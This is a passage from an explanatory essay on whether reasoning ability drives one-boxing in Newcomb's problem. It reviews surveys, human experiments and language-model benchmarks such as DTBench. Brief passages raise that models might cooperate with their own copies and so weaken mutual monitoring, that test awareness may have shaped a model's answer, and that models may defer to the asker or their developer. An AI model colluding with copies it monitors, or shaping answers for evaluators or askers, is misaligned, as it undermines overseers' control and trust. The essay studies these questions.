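But the survey compared different people at different stages of their careers, so self-selection could produce the same figures. If nobody changed their mind, two-boxers would need to be only about 1.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become faculty. This could happen even if nobody cared about Newcomb's problem, as long as a general outlook led people both to philosophy and to two-boxing. Two-boxers in the survey were more likely to be atheists and to think that consciousness is physical. But the correlation with atheism was only 0.125, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation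 in answers, so a shared outlook on religion can't explain much by itself.

Teaching may also contribute, because some students probably adopt their teacher's view, and most faculty with an opinion favour two boxes. The survey can't distinguish these students from those who found the arguments convincing.

These figures also don't include any test of reasoning. Philosophy faculty have passed many exams and competed for scarce jobs, so they would probably outscore undergraduates on such a test. If so, the survey is mild evidence against the hypothesis. But faculty are also older and have read more philosophy, and either difference could affect their answers more than ability does.

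### Why LessWrong favours one box

On LessWrong, one-boxers outnumber two-boxers by about nine to one. Shulman, who would take one box himself, considers several explanations.

One possibility is that people on the forum are hedging between decision theories, as in the wager discussed earlier. Shulman polled the forum and found that a majority were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident. People this confident don't seem to be hedging, but Shulman calls the poll a weak test. Someone could also be 99% sure they should one-box because they think a little doubt about CDT is enough to justify it.

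A second explanation is that LessWrong's members have read different things. Some computer scientists study prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's source code, and this work encourages people to ask which decision procedure they would want to program. Shulman guesses that reading this work would move new graduate students in philosophy toward one-boxing, but he doubts that it could turn a nearly three-to-one majority for two-boxing into a nine-to-one majority for one-boxing.

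The forum's members also saw an unbalanced presentation of the problem, since almost all of the forum's posts on decision theory argued for one-boxing or assumed it. The members had less philosophical training on average than professional philosophers. Shulman suggests that their opinion might move toward two-boxing if academic decision theorists argued for it on the forum, or if there were less social pressure to one-box.

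Several people who replied to the post credited Yudkowsky's influence. One had first encountered the problem elsewhere and already found one-boxing obvious, which suggests that the forum also attracts one-boxers. Another thought that two-boxing appeals to people who see themselves as rational, because one-boxing feels like magical thinking. A third proposed asking similar people who had never read about Newcomb's problem on the forum. An even split would probably mean that the forum had persuaded its members, whereas the same nine-to-one preference for one-boxing as on the forum would probably mean that it had attracted people who already agreed.

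The difference between LessWrong and the specialists is hard to explain by reasoning ability. The forum's members would have to be much better reasoners than people who study decision theory for a living, and nobody has shown that they are. What people read and whom they talk to probably affects their answers a lot. Ability could still have a smaller effect, but detecting it would require comparing better and worse reasoners within the same community.

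### Newcomb's problem in experiments

Experiments can give everyone the same description of the problem, but it is hard to make the predictor believable. In an early experiment from 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants would take one box. The sample was tiny, and it was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice couldn't affect the prediction. Anyone who thought it could would have a causal reason to take one box, even if they followed CDT.

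Shafir and Tversky ran another experiment in 1992, and 65% of their participants took one box. They suggested that uncertainty can incline people toward one-boxing. A person might take both boxes if they knew the opaque box was full, and also if they knew it was empty, but fail to combine the two cases when they don't know which is true. They would then take one box because they missed the dominance argument, not because they rejected it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* suggests that uncertainty is less likely to have this effect when people consider concrete methods of prediction.

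*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four newer experiments with 1,305 people. In the first two, participants played for real money. One box always held $1. The other held $3 if the predictor had foreseen that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters told some participants that an AI system had made the prediction and told others that a random device had decided. Participants had to pass a comprehension check before playing.

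| Experiment | Random device: took one box | "AI" predictor: took one box |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |

In the last row, participants with the "AI" predictor first chatted with a language model about their attitudes to risk and luck. At the end it claimed to know what they would do next. This made no significant difference.

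The AI system didn't predict anything. In the first experiment it put $3 in the box for everyone, so one-boxers left with $3 and two-boxers with $4. Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicts. The loss is smallest if every box is full, because a one-boxer then gives up $1 out of a possible $4, and largest if every box is empty, because that $1 is then the only money available. With a real predictor that was 75% accurate, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers, averaging $2.25 instead of $1.75.

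Under EDT, a predictor needs much higher accuracy in this game than in the original problem, because the guaranteed sum is a third of the hidden one. The cut-off is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 67%. In the second experiment, participants facing the "AI" predictor estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

V(both boxes) = $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14.

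So by the average participant's own estimate, both EDT and CDT recommended taking both boxes. Some participants may have trusted the AI much more than the average, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Many one-boxers were therefore probably not calculating expected values as EDT requires.

Naito and Shirado offer a different account, in which one-boxing also depends on a tendency to act as one expects to act. Someone who expects to take one box, and believes the AI has foreseen this, may feel bound to do so. When participants explained their choices, one-boxers often mentioned the AI's prediction, while two-boxers more often described their choice as independent of it. But some people gave up the dollar even when a random device replaced the AI, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends. Presumably some of the one-boxers with the "AI" predictor also had reasons unrelated to prediction.

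The third experiment used stories instead of money. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will pursue interviews elsewhere. Another equally attractive company then invites you to an interview. Declining corresponds to one-boxing, because it is evidence that you have the first job but can't help you get it. Across three such stories, people made the one-boxing choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. So people's willingness to one-box isn't limited to predictions made by AI.

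In the fourth experiment, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, one-boxers kept finding an empty box, and by the last round only 30.6% of people took one box. When it always predicted one-boxing, the share of one-boxers stayed about the same, although taking both boxes would have earned an extra dollar each round. Unlike the simple learners discussed earlier, people didn't reliably shift toward the action that paid more, at least over five rounds.

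Naito and Shirado's most relevant result for the hypothesis is which people took one box. They found no association between one-boxing and beliefs about free will, feelings about AI or sociodemographic characteristics. But one-boxers scored higher on AI literacy (awareness of AI systems and skill at using and evaluating them) and were more willing to take risks. The AI literacy result makes it less likely that people one-boxed because they didn't understand AI. However, AI literacy is much narrower than general reasoning ability, and people who know a lot about AI may be more likely to have seen Newcomb's problem before.

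The second result suggests how intelligent people could one-box more often without reasoning differently about the problem. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* cites evidence that intelligent people are less averse to risk. If they also give up a guaranteed dollar more readily because they are more willing to gamble, one-boxing would increase with ability. An experiment that measured ability would therefore have to measure attitudes to risk as well.

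These games may also not be close enough to Newcomb's problem. According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, participants in a genuine version believe, on strong evidence, that they know how accurate the predictor is. Naito and Shirado told participants nothing about accuracy because they wanted to see what people would assume about an AI. Some who took two boxes in their experiment might therefore have taken one if they had known that the predictor had a proven record.

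### Intelligence and the prisoner's dilemma

The 2013 experiment on defection and intelligence did test reasoning ability. Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine recruited 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, and paired them for a single prisoner's dilemma. Partners sat in separate rooms and never met. Each chose "green" (cooperate) or "red" (defect), with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
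|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each person received £5 for coming and up to £5 more depending on the result. Afterwards they had 20 minutes to answer 33 questions from a nonverbal intelligence test. Of those who scored above the median, 37% had cooperated, compared with 53% of the rest. Defectors had an average IQ of 122.8 and cooperators 116.7, although the experimenters had to use another test's norms to convert scores into IQs.

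After adjusting for sex and for a video described below, Kanazawa and Fontaine found that 15 extra IQ points nearly halved the odds of cooperating. This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few subjects. The standard error they report gives a 95% confidence interval from a 4% reduction in the odds to a 72% reduction. If the hypothesis is about what happens as agents become very capable, the top half of the subjects is more relevant. In that half, people with higher scores were slightly more likely to cooperate, though with only 30 people this could easily be chance.

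Kanazawa and Fontaine think that people evolved to deal with others they might meet again, and that intelligent people find it easier to grasp that a game is anonymous and won't be repeated. Half the subjects made their choice in front of a video of a young man playing the same game. He couldn't see them, but 56% of these subjects cooperated, compared with 35% of those who faced a blank screen. The video seemed to affect mainly people with lower scores, as the explanation predicts, but the difference in its effect on lower and higher scorers was not statistically significant.

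If this explanation is right, the intelligent subjects understood the rules better, which doesn't tell us which decision theory they would follow once they understood them. A prisoner's dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem only for a player who thinks the partner's choice is correlated with their own. Let m be the player's probability that the two will choose alike. EDT recommends cooperating when

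3 × m > 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m),

which simplifies to m > 5/7, or about 71%. Overall, 31 of the 68 subjects cooperated, so if partners chose independently, they would have made the same choice only about half the time. A student who expected this would defect under EDT as well as CDT. FDT would agree unless the student thought the partner was running much the same decision procedure. The same student might still cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma.

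A cooperator might have been an evidential reasoner who thought, "People like me will choose as I do," but might also have been generous or felt watched. The experiment would have been more informative about one-boxing if the experimenters had asked subjects how likely their partner was to choose as they did. Without those answers, the results are weak evidence for a drift toward two-boxing.

Other studies had different results, but the games they used are no closer to Newcomb's problem. Burks and colleagues found in 2009 that more intelligent people cooperated more when they moved first in a prisoner's dilemma and their partner then responded. The effect was no longer significant after they adjusted for attitudes to risk. Jones reported in 2008 that cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas was higher at universities whose students had higher test scores. In both kinds of game, cooperating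 can cause the partner to cooperate later, so someone who follows CDT may have good reason to cooperate.

### Whether able people's choices are evidence of what is rational

If a better experiment did find that intelligent people favour one box, some psychologists would treat this as evidence that one-boxing is rational. They rely on the understanding/acceptance principle, which Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974. It holds that the better people understand a correct rule of reasoning, the more readily they accept it. If better understanding leads people away from a proposed rule, the rule may be wrong. *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (Stanovich and West, 1999) applied this principle to several standard problems from research on biases, using both experiments and correlations across individuals.

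The principle is easiest to apply to a question like the well-known one about Linda, a woman with a history of political activism. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics replied that people reasonably take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. But in a group of 150 people, the 29 who avoided the supposed mistake had scored an average of 82 points higher than the rest on the SAT, an American university admissions test. This suggests that the common answer really is a mistake, or at least that careful people don't read "bank teller" that way.

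Other problems give results that are less convenient for defenders of the principle. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test always detects it but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. By Bayes' theorem, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has slightly under a 2% chance of having the disease. Yet people who put the chance above 90% showed higher cognitive ability than people who put it below 10%. A defender could conclude that the standard answer is wrong for this problem, as some philosophers have argued, while others will conclude that intelligent people can be confidently mistaken.

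In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2000) questions whether the principle can help us choose between rival theories of rationality and finds little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully. The paper's subtitle is "I understand it, but don't accept it", and a well-read two-boxer might say the same about EDT. Such a person can state the case for taking one box and calculate its expected value correctly, so their refusal isn't a sign that they misunderstand it.

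A more general objection is that the principle derives an "ought" from an "is". To get from the fact that able people take one box to the conclusion that everyone ought to, we must assume that able people are more likely to be right about this kind of question. In arithmetic we can check that assumption by marking their answers. In Newcomb's problem two theories of rationality compete, and we would have to decide which is correct before we could mark anything. On this view, we therefore can't use data about which theory people follow to establish which one they should follow.

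A defender of the principle can reply that able people's choices are evidence rather than proof. We often trust experts when we can't check their answers, and ability that helps with every question we can check might also help with those we can't. This is reasonable, but the principle is then only as strong as the analogy between the two kinds of question. The hypothesis doesn't need the principle, because it predicts only what able agents will endorse.

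One-boxers who do rely on the principle also have to account for the surveys. If specialists understand Newcomb's problem best, their preference supports two-boxing. Shulman says that expert opinion gives him reason to re-examine his own view. A one-boxer could answer that self-selection or teaching produced the specialists' majority, but the same doubts apply to the much larger one-boxing majority on LessWrong.

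## Reading the evidence from language models

Hardly any studies have measured both how well people reason and what they think of Newcomb's problem. Measuring both is much easier with language models, because researchers can ask every model the same several hundred questions. Models that reason better lean further toward one-boxing, though it isn't clear that better reasoning is the cause.

### What DTBench measures

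DTBench's 537 multiple-choice questions all concern Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second specialist, Emery Cooper, checked the answers to the 407 capability questions. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, so a model that scores 70% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Epoch AI's ability score excludes the 130 attitude questions, which have no correct answers. For those questions, Epoch AI separately records how often a model's answer matches EDT's recommendation. The scoring therefore doesn't force ability and agreement with EDT to rise together.

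*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines DTBench's capability questions with two broader tests, one of how well models judge arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and one of whether their beliefs and preferences are consistent. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. That leaves only about eight mistakes, so DTBench can barely distinguish the best models from one another. It also measures something narrower than general reasoning, since Opus 5, not Fable 5, scored highest on the combined index.

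### How closely ability and attitude are linked

Oesterheld and colleagues had already found a link between capability and one-boxing in 2024. In 2026 the team behind DTBench looked again with newer models. They measured how strongly a preference for EDT over CDT correlates with the capability score, with results on TextArena (a leaderboard that isn't about decision theory) and with release date:

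| Models | DTBench capability | TextArena | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All developers | 0.80 | – | – |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 | – | – |

The correlation for Anthropic's models is very close to 1, the value it would have if they lay exactly on a rising line. Capability scores account for 94% of the variation in these models' attitudes, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's models. The TextArena figures make it less likely that the link between capability and attitudes reflects only expertise in decision theory.

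The correlation with release date makes the result for Anthropic much harder to interpret. Its newer flagship models are more capable than its older ones, but they were also trained differently. Anything that Anthropic increased steadily over those years, such as its number of employees, would probably correlate with both ability and attitude. OpenAI's models also became more capable over time, but their attitudes correlated much less strongly with ability. If attitude depended only on reasoning ability, the relationship should be more similar across the two companies' models.

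Leaving out Anthropic's models hardly changes the overall correlation, so the trend isn't limited to one company. But models from the same developer share much of their training, so each additional model adds less evidence than an unrelated subject would.

Anthropic has asked its own recent models the same questions and found the same link between capability and agreement with EDT. Its *System Card* (2026) reports this result for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same finding from Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. These replications show that the measurement is repeatable, but they provide little evidence about what causes the link, because they use the same questions on models from a single developer.

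Anthropic's other result, from varying how much each model reasoned before answering, is more informative. With more reasoning, models scored higher on the capability questions and agreed with EDT more often. A model's training is the same at every setting, so differences in training can't explain this change on their own. The DTBench team tried a similar check on the newest models, but extra reasoning barely improved their capability scores, so the results were too noisy to interpret.

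Anthropic has a practical reason to measure this. Models inclined toward EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating, which could make it riskier to have them monitor one another. Other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with them.

### Whether the trend is toward EDT or FDT

DTBench's attitude questions separate EDT from CDT, but FDT agrees with EDT on nearly all of them, so a model that followed FDT would look as if it followed EDT. Critics of EDT say that it advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, whereas FDT does not. Defenders of EDT reject this reading, usually by appealing to the tickle defence, so the developers included very few smoking lesion questions and didn't assume that EDT advises against smoking. EDT and FDT do differ in a few other cases, such as the blackmail over a possible scandal described earlier, where EDT recommends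 paying and FDT recommends refusing.

EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in the standard problem, so the hypothesis could be true whichever theory the models favour. But the theory they favour might affect what still more capable models choose, because Huttegger's argument that self-knowledge leads to two-boxing applies to followers of EDT but not of FDT.

When asked directly which decision theory they prefer, models typically name FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) over ordinary EDT. Under UDT, a close relative of FDT, an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT.

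Anthropic also read what Mythos 5 wrote while it worked through the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

A model that picked at random would side with FDT in at least 10 of the 12 disagreements only about one time in 50. Those 10 answers fit a preference for CDT equally well, but the other 90 don't. Anthropic suggests that the trend may be better described as one toward FDT. However, it relied on Mythos 5's own account of what FDT recommends, because no expert has labelled the questions for FDT. A model that brings up FDT unprompted may also be more inclined to follow it.

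The results for Opus 4.7 fit this account less well. Cooper reviewed the questions on which it did not consistently give EDT's answer, and kept 17 after excluding some that were badly suited. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from EDT there. Of the other four, the theories clearly differ on two, one is unclear, and one mentions EDT by name. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion. Cooper thinks both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

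Cooper excluded 16 further questions because the answers depend on more than which decision theory a model prefers. Some are about whether an argument for one of the theories is any good. A model that favours EDT might reject a poor argument for it, and the scoring would count this as agreement with CDT. Anthropic's graph of the results for Opus 4.7 probably included these questions, in which case it understates how often the model sides with EDT.

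### Better reasoning or a more consistent bias

If the case for one-boxing is stronger, models that follow arguments better should be more likely to accept it. The hypothesis depends on this explanation. One reader of the 2026 result considered CDT wrong and took the trend as a sign that models are becoming less confused about decision theory. But the same data could come from models that all prefer EDT equally strongly, if the more capable models are just better at working out which answer EDT implies.

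Suppose that every model picks EDT's answer 80% of the time when it understands a question with two options, and guesses when it doesn't. A weak model understands 20% of the questions and a strong one understands 90%. Their rates of agreement with EDT are

weak model: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

strong model: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

Agreement rises by 21 percentage points although the preference has not changed at all.

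Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. They then used a regression to predict each model's attitude to a scenario from its understanding of that scenario and its overall capability. Overall capability helped to predict the answers even after the regression accounted for understanding of the particular scenario. It should not have helped if more capable models were merely applying a fixed bias more consistently.

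This counts against the fixed bias as a complete explanation, but the check depends on how well it measures understanding. If a scenario had two capability questions, a model that guessed would get both right 16% of the time. When it did, the regression would treat it as understanding the scenario as well as a model that had worked out the answers. Overall capability helps identify the lucky guessers, so it could predict attitudes even if the preference were the same in every model.

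The effect of extra reasoning also has more than one explanation. A model that thinks for longer may find the better argument, or it may just understand the question and apply an existing preference. It also has more time to recall what people have written. In a transcript published by Anthropic, Mythos 5 worked through the scandal blackmail problem and decided against paying. It calculated what the theories imply, but it also recognised the problem from the 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was "No". Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced the model's choice.

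### What the models have read

Text by people who favour one-boxing could have shaped the models' answers. Readers of the 2026 result suggested that Anthropic might be training more on LessWrong, a forum where a large majority one-box. One reader was fairly sure that Claude models are trained on the forum or on text it has heavily influenced, but less sure that this explains the trend. Anthropic says that it trains on public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, but not how much of this comes from LessWrong.

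Such text could raise capability and agreement with EDT together. For example, an essay might explain what EDT and CDT imply in Newcomb's problem and then argue for taking one box. A model that remembered more of the essay would do better on the capability questions and agree more with the author. This would make it less surprising that Claude's attitudes follow its capability so closely.

But training on text about Newcomb's problem would hardly improve a model's general performance, and attitudes also correlate with TextArena results. Defenders of this explanation could reply that stronger models learn more from all their training text, including essays on decision theory. They would still have to explain why the models pick up the forum's view rather than that of academic specialists, who mostly prefer two boxes. The amount of text on each side might matter, as might how developers later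 train the model to weigh its sources. People outside the companies can't easily check either possibility without access to the training data.

Developers may also pass attitudes on to one another through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. One reader wondered whether other companies, especially Chinese ones, had picked up a preference for EDT by distilling Claude. The correlation of 0.78 without Anthropic's models doesn't rule this out, because it excludes Claude but not models that may have learned from it. Fable 5's safeguards include a classifier for detecting distillation attempts, so Anthropic evidently takes the possibility of distillation seriously, but this is far from showing that distillation spread a preference for EDT.

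Another reader argued that the shift toward EDT must be a side effect of other training, because developers were unlikely to have all trained their models toward it on purpose. Distillation weakens this argument, because one developer's deliberate choice could spread to several companies' models. Even if the shift was accidental, that would not show that better reasoning caused it, since a change in the mix of training text could have the same effect.

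### Training with other agents

Models increasingly work alongside other models, and reinforcement learning in these settings might teach them to expect similar agents to act alike. One reader thought this was the most likely cause of the trend, but said most such training they knew of was not adversarial.

However, cooperative training would not necessarily favour EDT. Suppose two copies of a model write software together and both receive the same reward if it works. Each copy does better by helping, whatever the other does, so both CDT and EDT recommend helping. The copies could become very good at cooperating without learning anything about cases in which the theories disagree. To learn about those cases, they would need training on tasks where each copy could gain by acting selfishly, but both would receive more reward if neither did.

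Training can also move models toward CDT, as it did in the Kimi K2.6 experiment. Anthropic also cites a more general argument that reinforcement learning may favour CDT, because many of its algorithms reinforce actions that cause the model to get a high reward. If this pressure is common in commercial training, something else must be outweighing it, since the models' attitudes have moved away from CDT. That could be better reasoning or any of the influences from training text.

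### Deference to philosophers

The same model can give different answers depending on whose opinion it gives. In an informal experiment from 2026, Fable 5 took both boxes under the default prompt, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. The experimenter reported that this instruction also made a big difference to other models, including the most capable.

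This suggests that models sometimes report what they take to be the expert view. But deference to philosophers can't easily explain why more capable models favour EDT, because philosophers lean toward two-boxing. If more capable models know philosophers' views better and defer to them more, the trend toward EDT would be even stronger without that deference.

The instruction to ignore philosophers' consensus may have added an influence as well as removing one. A person who gives that instruction seems to doubt the consensus, so [Fable 5's] change of mind could be deference to the person asking.

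Claude might instead be predicting what Anthropic would like it to say. If more capable models are better at guessing this, that would fit the unusually close correlation for Anthropic's models. The experimenter pointed out that a prompt about philosophers does not test this explanation directly. It is still a conjecture, and it assumes that Anthropic has a preference about decision theory that its models could infer.

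Fable 5's reversal is also a reason to give little weight to informal polls of chatbots, such as the one in which nine models all endorsed one-boxing. A single famous question is easy to recognise, and changing one sentence in the prompt might have changed the count. Even if every answer was sincere, the poll can't show that ability affects the choice, because all nine models gave the same answer.

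### What models do when their opponent is similar

Competition rewards what models do, so it matters whether they also act as EDT or FDT recommends. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues published a test of nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and sampled 10 decisions at each level.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
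|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, with the switch to always between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level and cooperates slowly more often |

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the six models in the first row would therefore have looked like followers of CDT. They cooperated only when they had evidence that the other player would choose as they did, and that evidence is irrelevant under CDT.

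The point at which they switched is roughly where evidential reasoning would put it. Suppose that two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with nothing. A model might treat the similarity score s as the probability that the other player does the same as it does, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 × s, and defecting is worth 1 for certain, so cooperation is better when s is above 50%. If the model instead assumes that a player who doesn't match it does the opposite, defecting is worth

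s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s,

and cooperation is better only when s is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

They also propose a formal account of such choices. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise stay put. A strategy is stable if no change looks profitable on that assumption. When b is 0, this is the usual Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as given. When b is 1, the only stable strategy is the one that is best if both players adopt it. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection is not when b is above 1/2. A player who abandons mutual cooperation then expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate, and a player who abandons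 mutual defection expects b × 2, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect.

The models' choices fitted this account more closely when they reasoned more. This behaviour gives the hypothesis some support that doesn't depend on models' statements about decision theory in general. But the study wasn't designed to compare weaker and stronger models, and it included some relatively small ones, so we can't tell from it whether cooperation rises with ability, as agreement with EDT does on DTBench.

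Cooperation could also come from kindness. To check this, Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for their own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models more often argued that players who reason alike will choose alike, and so should choose what is best for both. This argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at high similarity. GPT-5.4 mini, however, tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity, as CDT recommends.

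A model's reasoning may look evidential even when its evidence is worthless. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which questions the similarity score supposedly came from. Some scores came from decision theory problems or moral dilemmas, and others from random die rolls and coin tosses. Similar coin tosses are no evidence that two models will make similar choices in a prisoner's dilemma, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the scores from random questions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. In the first test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

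Haiku's odd pattern also depended on the prompt. When the prompt named a source for the similarity score, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with similarity and was generally high at 60% and above. Its first results therefore don't show that Haiku favours CDT when it faces an exact copy.

Models also tend to overestimate how similar they are to each other. When they read each other's answers and reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they judged each other highly similar, although their answers often differed. They cooperated fairly often based on those judgements. When they instead received a score based on how often their answers matched, they defected almost every time. A model that cooperates because it wrongly thinks another model is like itself may be applying EDT correctly to a false belief. Better reasoning could correct that belief and make the model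 defect more often without changing its view of Newcomb's problem.

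## Designing a test that could refute the hypothesis

Language models that reason better have usually had different training too, and people who study decision theory have read different things from everyone else. A proper test would change reasoning ability on its own and see whether one-boxing follows. It has six steps:

1. Measure general reasoning ability on tasks that have nothing to do with decision theory.
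2. Measure endorsement with a wide range of attitude questions.
3. Measure conduct in Newcomb's problem, with real stakes and a predictor of known accuracy.
4. Change ability while keeping everything else as similar as possible.
5. Let competition act on three populations and see what it selects for.
6. Compare the results with predictions written down in advance.

### Measuring ability and endorsement

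The ability test could cover mathematics, programming, law and the interpretation of experiments, but it should leave out Newcomb-like problems. Questions for language models should be newer than the models' training data. A test for people needs enough questions to distinguish their abilities. The popular Cognitive Reflection Test has only three, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a group of 346 students, 56% solved none of them, so the test couldn't rank those students against one another.

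DTBench's capability questions are still useful for checking that subjects understand the scenarios, but that check should be separate from the ability score.

Experimenters can measure endorsement by asking people which choice is more rational, in addition to observing what they choose. Naito and Shirado did this in their second experiment and offered "Not sure" as an answer.

A single question is too coarse, though. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100, so there is no difference in their preferences that ability could explain. One finer measure is the visible sum at which a subject switches to taking both boxes. With a 75% accurate predictor and a possible $1,000,000 in the opaque box, a follower of EDT switches at $500,000, while a follower of CDT takes both boxes even if the visible sum is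 one dollar. Other subjects may switch in between.

The questions should also vary the setting, using job offers, medical tests and copies as well as boxes. Experimenters should ask models each question many times. One reader of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked DeepSeek R1 twice whether a priori knowledge exists, and it answered yes the first time and no the second.

### Building a predictor of known accuracy

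Experimenters have often faked the predictor. Shafir and Tversky told their 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions. They also told them that 92% of people who took one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, and only about a dollar was at stake. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* points out, these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. Still, the figures suggest that a real predictor is possible.

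The same paper describes how to build such a predictor. It sorts people into categories, such as whether they have studied philosophy, and learns how often people in each category take one box. Suppose that 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers but 89% of two-boxers. To make it equally accurate for both, the experimenters can have it predict one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group.

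Participants must not know too much about how the predictions are made. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only what she studies, and that most philosophy students take both boxes, can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both.

There is also a circularity, because people's choices may depend on how accurate they think the predictor is. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* suggests giving an initial group a made-up accuracy figure, checking whether a real predictor could achieve it given their choices, and trying a lower figure if not. An ethics committee might object to the deception. A slower but honest method would be to tell the first group that the predictor is untested, tell the next group how well it did, and repeat until its accuracy stabilizes.

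The sums matter as well. With $1 in the transparent box and $20 or nothing in the other, EDT favours one box whenever accuracy exceeds 52.5%. At 70% accuracy it gives

V(one box) = 0.7 × $20 = $14

V(both boxes) = $1 + 0.3 × $20 = $7.

This is a clearer test than Naito and Shirado's game with $1 and $3, where the average participant's estimate of the accuracy was too low for EDT to favour one box. The experimenters can also replace some of the predictions with coin tosses and tell participants the resulting accuracy. At 50%, EDT recommends both boxes, so anyone who still takes one box has some other reason. The experimenters should therefore measure how much more common one-boxing is in a group facing a good predictor than in a group facing a coin.

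### Predicting choices from behaviour and writing

A predictor could use participants' mouse movements instead of categories. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports predicting choices this way with 73% accuracy. But overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a predictor. If 73% of participants took one box, a program that always predicted one-boxing would be just as accurate, but wrong about every two-boxer. For the test to be a genuine Newcomb's problem, the predictor would also have to use only movements made before it filled the box.

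People have some ability to predict one another. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, 422 raters guessed how strangers had behaved in a prisoner's dilemma and did better than chance. Around 2001, an undergraduate planned a questionnaire to predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem. The student wanted to hide the problem among ordinary personality tests, then give it again for real money, using the first answer as the prediction, but couldn't get enough other tests and had no money for the prizes.

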